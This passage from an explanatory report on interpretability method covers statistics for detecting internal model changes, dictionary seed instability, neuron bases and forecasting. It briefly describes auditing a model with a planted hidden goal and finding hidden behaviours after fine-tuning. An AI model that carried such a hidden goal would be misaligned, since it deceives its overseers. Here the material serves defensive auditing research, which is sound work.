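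The analyst fits the politeness direction separately in each copy, using other tickets, because training may have rotated it. Suppose the average fall is 0.2 in the baseline copies and 1.1 in the fine-tuned ones. The difference of 0.9 passes the threshold. If the average fall in the fine-tuned copies had been only 0.5, the claim would have failed, even if a probe could detect politeness perfectly after fine-tuning.

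Choosing the layer in advance matters as much as choosing the threshold in advance. An analyst who tests 32 layers, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has an 81% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

The swap might also work by changing something that usually accompanies bluntness, such as anger. Barez and colleagues recommend testing a feature's specificity, or whether its effect matches the concept it supposedly represents. Here, the analyst could add tickets that are angry but polite.

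### Chance results in a large search

An analyst without a hypothesis may instead search a whole dictionary for latents that changed. With 16,384 latents and a 1% false-positive rate, about 164 will appear to have changed even if none did. If the search returns 400 latents, around two-fifths of them probably didn't change.

The strictest remedy divides the error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false result, each latent would need a p-value below 0.000003. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false results instead. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

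p₍ₖ₎ ≤ qk/m,

where m is the number of tests and q the acceptable share. With q = 10%, the analyst can keep 50 latents if the fiftieth p-value is at most 0.0003.

Running more text through two models makes the p-values smaller, but it shows only that these two models differ. Supporting a claim about the training method requires several training runs. With five fine-tuned and five baseline runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, so a latent that the training didn't affect has a 1/252 chance of being stronger in every fine-tuned run than in any baseline run. Among 16,384 such latents, about 65 would meet this criterion by chance.

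The practical solution is to use some runs and texts to choose a latent and others to test it. If no latent changed and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest apparent increase among 16,384 latents is still typically about four standard errors. On new data, that latent's expected change is zero. The held-out data should be whole texts, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as new evidence. Texts from another source also test whether the claim holds more widely. If the difference for politeness fell from 0.9 to 0.3 on tickets about another product, the claim would hold only for the original product.

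A random-direction control tests whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect. The analyst repeats the swap along 99 random directions and scales each change to the length of the politeness swap. Without scaling, the random changes would be too small for a fair comparison, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions captures only about 1/64 of the distance between two activations. Directions fitted after shuffling the labels "polite" and "blunt" are a stricter control because the activations tend to vary more along them. If the politeness direction were no different from the 99 controls, its swap would have a larger effect than all of them only 1% of the time.

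### Important features with little variance

A search can also miss a real change, because a network may represent an important feature only weakly. In experiments that Lampinen and colleagues published in 2024, a small network learned two features of 32-bit strings equally well. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other bits were on. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's representations, while the hard one explained about 5%.

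The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were quickly getting better at the hard one. The easy feature determined one of the two outputs throughout, but someone comparing checkpoints could wrongly conclude that the networks relied on it more and more.

Two causes account for most of the gap. Networks usually learn easy features first, and there are more ways to represent a nonlinear feature, so its variance is spread over more patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four input bits, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%.

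No simple correction works in every case, because the bias can reverse. Residual image networks trained to name the colour, texture and shape of single objects represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first.

Similarity scores have the same bias. Suppose a layer contains only the two bit features, with variances of 50 and 5, and training deletes the hard feature. Linear CKA between the old and new layers would still be 0.995, although the network could no longer do half of its task. In a 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues show that, by RSA, a network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

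Dictionaries probably have the same problem, because a sparse autoencoder minimises squared error, and reconstructing high-variance features reduces that error more. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this, but a dictionary that explains 89% of the variance leaves 11% unexplained, so it could miss two features that each account for as much variance as the hard one.

Interventions help only partly, because researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to intervene on, and so may confirm one cause without testing others. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features explain. In the bit task, this check would quickly show that the easy feature has no effect on half of the outputs.

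The size of the intervention also matters. The hard feature took up less variance, so a smaller change was enough to flip its output. Adding equally long vectors for both features would therefore exaggerate the network's reliance on the hard one. Swapping values between real inputs avoids this because each feature changes by its natural amount.

### How much a dictionary depends on its seed

Some apparent changes come from the dictionary rather than the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same activations of Pythia 160M in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired latents across the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the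 same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

A researcher might train one dictionary before fine-tuning and another afterwards, and count every unmatched latent as new. This method would count 58% of the latents in Pythia as new even if the model hadn't changed.

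Unmatched latents can still have convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to word fragments.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears. For their main test they trained 96 dictionaries with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared types of dictionary, here with about 60 latents active at a time:

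| Type | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK (only the strongest latents stay active) | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Stability doesn't guarantee a correct description of change. The L1 penalty gives the most stable latents here, but in crosscoders it also makes shared features look new. Even after the dictionary had trained on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

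Removing unstable latents hurt the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents because they are active less often. The unstable latents also weren't random, because those from different seeds covered much the same subspace.

An experiment with 100 known features shows how dictionaries trained with different seeds can learn different latents. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions of a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each seed led to a different set. A claim about such a region should concern the whole subspace, since any single latent in it may be an artifact of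 the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Few latents were stable across seeds, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Retraining the dictionary with other seeds therefore detects a failure that high description scores would hide.

Even a stable latent can misrepresent a change. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S stays inactive on "short" because a separate latent for "short" includes part of its direction. If this happened between two checkpoints, the general latent would seem to weaken, but a probe for the first letter would show that the model still represented it.

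### Latents or neurons

Researchers can avoid depending on the dictionary's random seed by tracking the network's own neurons, the hidden units in its MLPs. Each neuron adds one direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Neuron 500 at one checkpoint is still neuron 500 at the next, so researchers don't need to match units within a run. Most of the field had nevertheless moved to dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

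*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread this evidence. In an early image network, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the network's size or training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. This estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata notes that it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

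Other results support parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders. In work from Anthropic published in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

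Critics doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

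Measurements across model sizes give the critics some support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested one Qwen model that uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

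These findings are compatible because most neurons can have a recognisable function even when any one computation involves too many of them for a person to follow. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

Neurons are the better starting point for describing change when both models come from the same run or the same base model. Using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

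Neurons have drawbacks too. A neuron's meaning can grow while its index stays the same. Cammarata describes one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a 1% error rate across all of them would give about 4,600 false results. MLP neurons also don't cover what attention adds to the residual stream, but a dictionary trained on that stream can include it. A claim is more credible if it holds for both neurons and latents.

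### Planting a known change

Researchers can test any of these methods on a change they already know about. For the ticket model, a colleague could train copies on data in which politeness determines the label for 0%, 5%, 20% or 100% of tickets. The analyst then examines the copies without knowing which is which. The 0% copies give the false alarm rate, and the others show how small a change the method can detect.

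Barez and colleagues describe an exercise of this kind in which several teams audited a model with a planted hidden goal. The goal stood in for one that might arise naturally in a future model. The teams used different techniques on the same model, so the techniques could also be compared.

However, planted changes may be easier to find than natural ones. They are often strong and narrow enough to leave traces even on unrelated text, and researchers usually know what kind of behaviour to expect. Nobody knows how much easier they are to find in general, because natural changes have no known correct description to check against.

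This uncertainty matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose a change has a 50% chance of being real, and the method reports a change 10% of the time when there is none. If the method detects 90% of real changes, a negative result lowers the chance to 10%. If it detects 90% of planted changes but only 30% of natural ones, the chance falls only to 44%. A test on planted changes is therefore more useful for identifying poor methods than for confirming good ones.

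### Predicting a change before it happens

Nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues point out. Researchers found the early signals, such as the progress measures for grokking, by studying the finished mechanism. In masked language models, for example, attention heads began to follow syntax before scores on a grammar test rose. Someone could have used this as an early warning of the rise, but only if they already knew what to measure.

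Looking for early warnings in hindsight also brings back the problem of multiple testing. If 100 measurements unrelated to the behaviour each jump once at a random point in training, about ten will jump in the tenth of the run just before the behaviour changes. Any of these could look like an early warning.

A few predictions were made before the results were known. The competition account of grokking predicted ungrokking and partial generalisation before experiments confirmed both. Biderman and colleagues proposed using smaller models and early checkpoints of a large model's training run to forecast which texts the large model would memorise. They argued that such forecasts should above all avoid misses, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, whereas a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used for a trial run. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small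 models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The last two forecasts rely mainly on what models output, so they don't show that internal signals give reliable warnings.

For the ticket model, a test made in advance could use 20 runs the company has planned, each with different training data. After 10% of each run, the analyst would measure the effect of the politeness swap and record a probability that the finished model will give different labels to the polite and blunt versions of a ticket in more than a tenth of pairs. The analyst would fix the signal, the formula for the probability and the definition of the outcome before the runs continue.

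| Recorded probability | Runs | Runs in which it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 5% | 15 | 1 |

The Brier score measures the error of such forecasts as the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.087, compared with 0.188 for a forecast of 25% in every run. The more important comparison is with a forecast based only on the model's answers at the same early checkpoint. If that forecast scored 0.08, the internal measure would have added nothing. If it scored 0.12, the internal measure would have the lower error, but one more missed case would have raised the internal measure's score to 0.132, so the analyst would need more than 20 runs to be confident of the advantage.
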